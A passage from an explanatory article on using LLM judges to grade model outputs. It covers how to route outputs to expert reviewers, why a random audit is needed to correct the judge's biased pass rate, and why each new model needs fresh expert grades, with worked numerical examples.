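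Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were smaller. The best judge in the table does better because it is right 95% of the time, while the model it grades is right only 69% of the time. Evaluators testing the strongest models will have trouble finding a judge that much more accurate than the model, unless a rubric or reference answer makes grading much easier than answering.

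### Deciding which outputs experts should read

The correction repairs the average but leaves the individual grades as they were. In the example, about 1,400 of the 8,000 outputs that the judge passed are bad, and the evaluator doesn't know which ones. If people will act on individual outputs, experts should see those most likely to be wrong or to do harm. The evaluator can route outputs in this order:

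1. Run the automated checks on everything. For code, this starts with the tests, and a change that fails a sound test needs no expert.
2. Send experts every output where a mistake could be serious, such as a change to password handling or advice to stop a drug, whatever the judge's verdict.
3. Send experts the disputed outputs, for example those on which two judges from different model families disagree, or where one judge gives different verdicts on repeated runs.
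4. Have experts audit a random sample of everything left, including outputs that failed the automated checks.

The third step is the least reliable. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. But they used the physicians' verdicts to identify the borderline answers, and an evaluator doesn't have those verdicts yet. An evaluator can't rely on the judge to abstain either, since the two best judges in the German study never did. Automated graders can also agree and be wrong, as when AI agents missed many of the thin tests that engineers found in SWE-Bench Pro. The random audit is meant to catch such errors.

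### Why flagged outputs cannot replace a random sample

Once experts have graded the flagged outputs, it is tempting to use those grades to correct the overall score. But the evaluator flagged them because the judge was likely to be wrong about them. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs are flagged:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge wrongly passes | 500 | 900 | 1,400 |
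| Judge wrongly fails | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Average of (expert − judge) | −38 points | −8 points | −11 points |

Applying the correction from the flagged outputs to the whole set gives 80 − 38, or 42%. Correcting only the flagged grades and keeping the judge's grades for the rest gives 76%. The true rate is 69%.

A random audit of the unflagged outputs solves the problem. If experts grade 300 of the 9,000, they should find about 30 wrong passes and six wrong fails, which means the automated pass rate for these outputs is about 8 points too high. That is a net 720 extra passes across the 9,000. The flagged outputs had a net 380 extra passes, so the corrected total is 8,000 − 380 − 720 = 6,900 passes, or 69%. In general, every output needs a known chance of reaching an expert, and the evaluator weights each graded output by the number of outputs it represents. Here the weight is 1 for a flagged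 output and 30 for an audited one, since 300 audited outputs represent 9,000.

This plan takes 1,300 expert grades and has a margin of error of about ±3.5 points. Grading 1,300 outputs at random would reduce the margin to ±2.3. Routing is worth the wider margin if the 620 wrong verdicts it fixes would otherwise reach users. An evaluator who only wants an overall score should use all 1,300 grades on a random sample.

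### A new model needs a new sample

The correction of −11 points applies only to the model whose outputs the experts graded. Suppose the judge passes 88% of a new model's outputs. The old correction would give the new model a score of 77%, eight points better than the old model. But its mistakes may be harder for the judge to detect. If the judge wrongly passes 20% of the new model's outputs and wrongly fails 2%, the right correction is −18 points and the true score is 70%, one point better than the old model.

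The correction can also change if the new model belongs to the judge's family, or if users start asking different kinds of questions. Changes to the judge matter just as much. Philipp and colleagues warn that their results may not hold after a provider updates its model, and advise checking judges against physicians' labels periodically. Judges trained specifically for grading need checking too. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats "future-proofing", or how well such a judge grades answers from later models, as a separate property to test.

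The evaluator should plan for at least as many expert grades for each new model as for the first, because a quick check of the old correction is not enough. With 100 expert grades, the new model's correction would have a margin of error of about ±8.5 points, so the check could easily miss a shift from −11 to −18. With 300, the margin would still be almost ±5 points.
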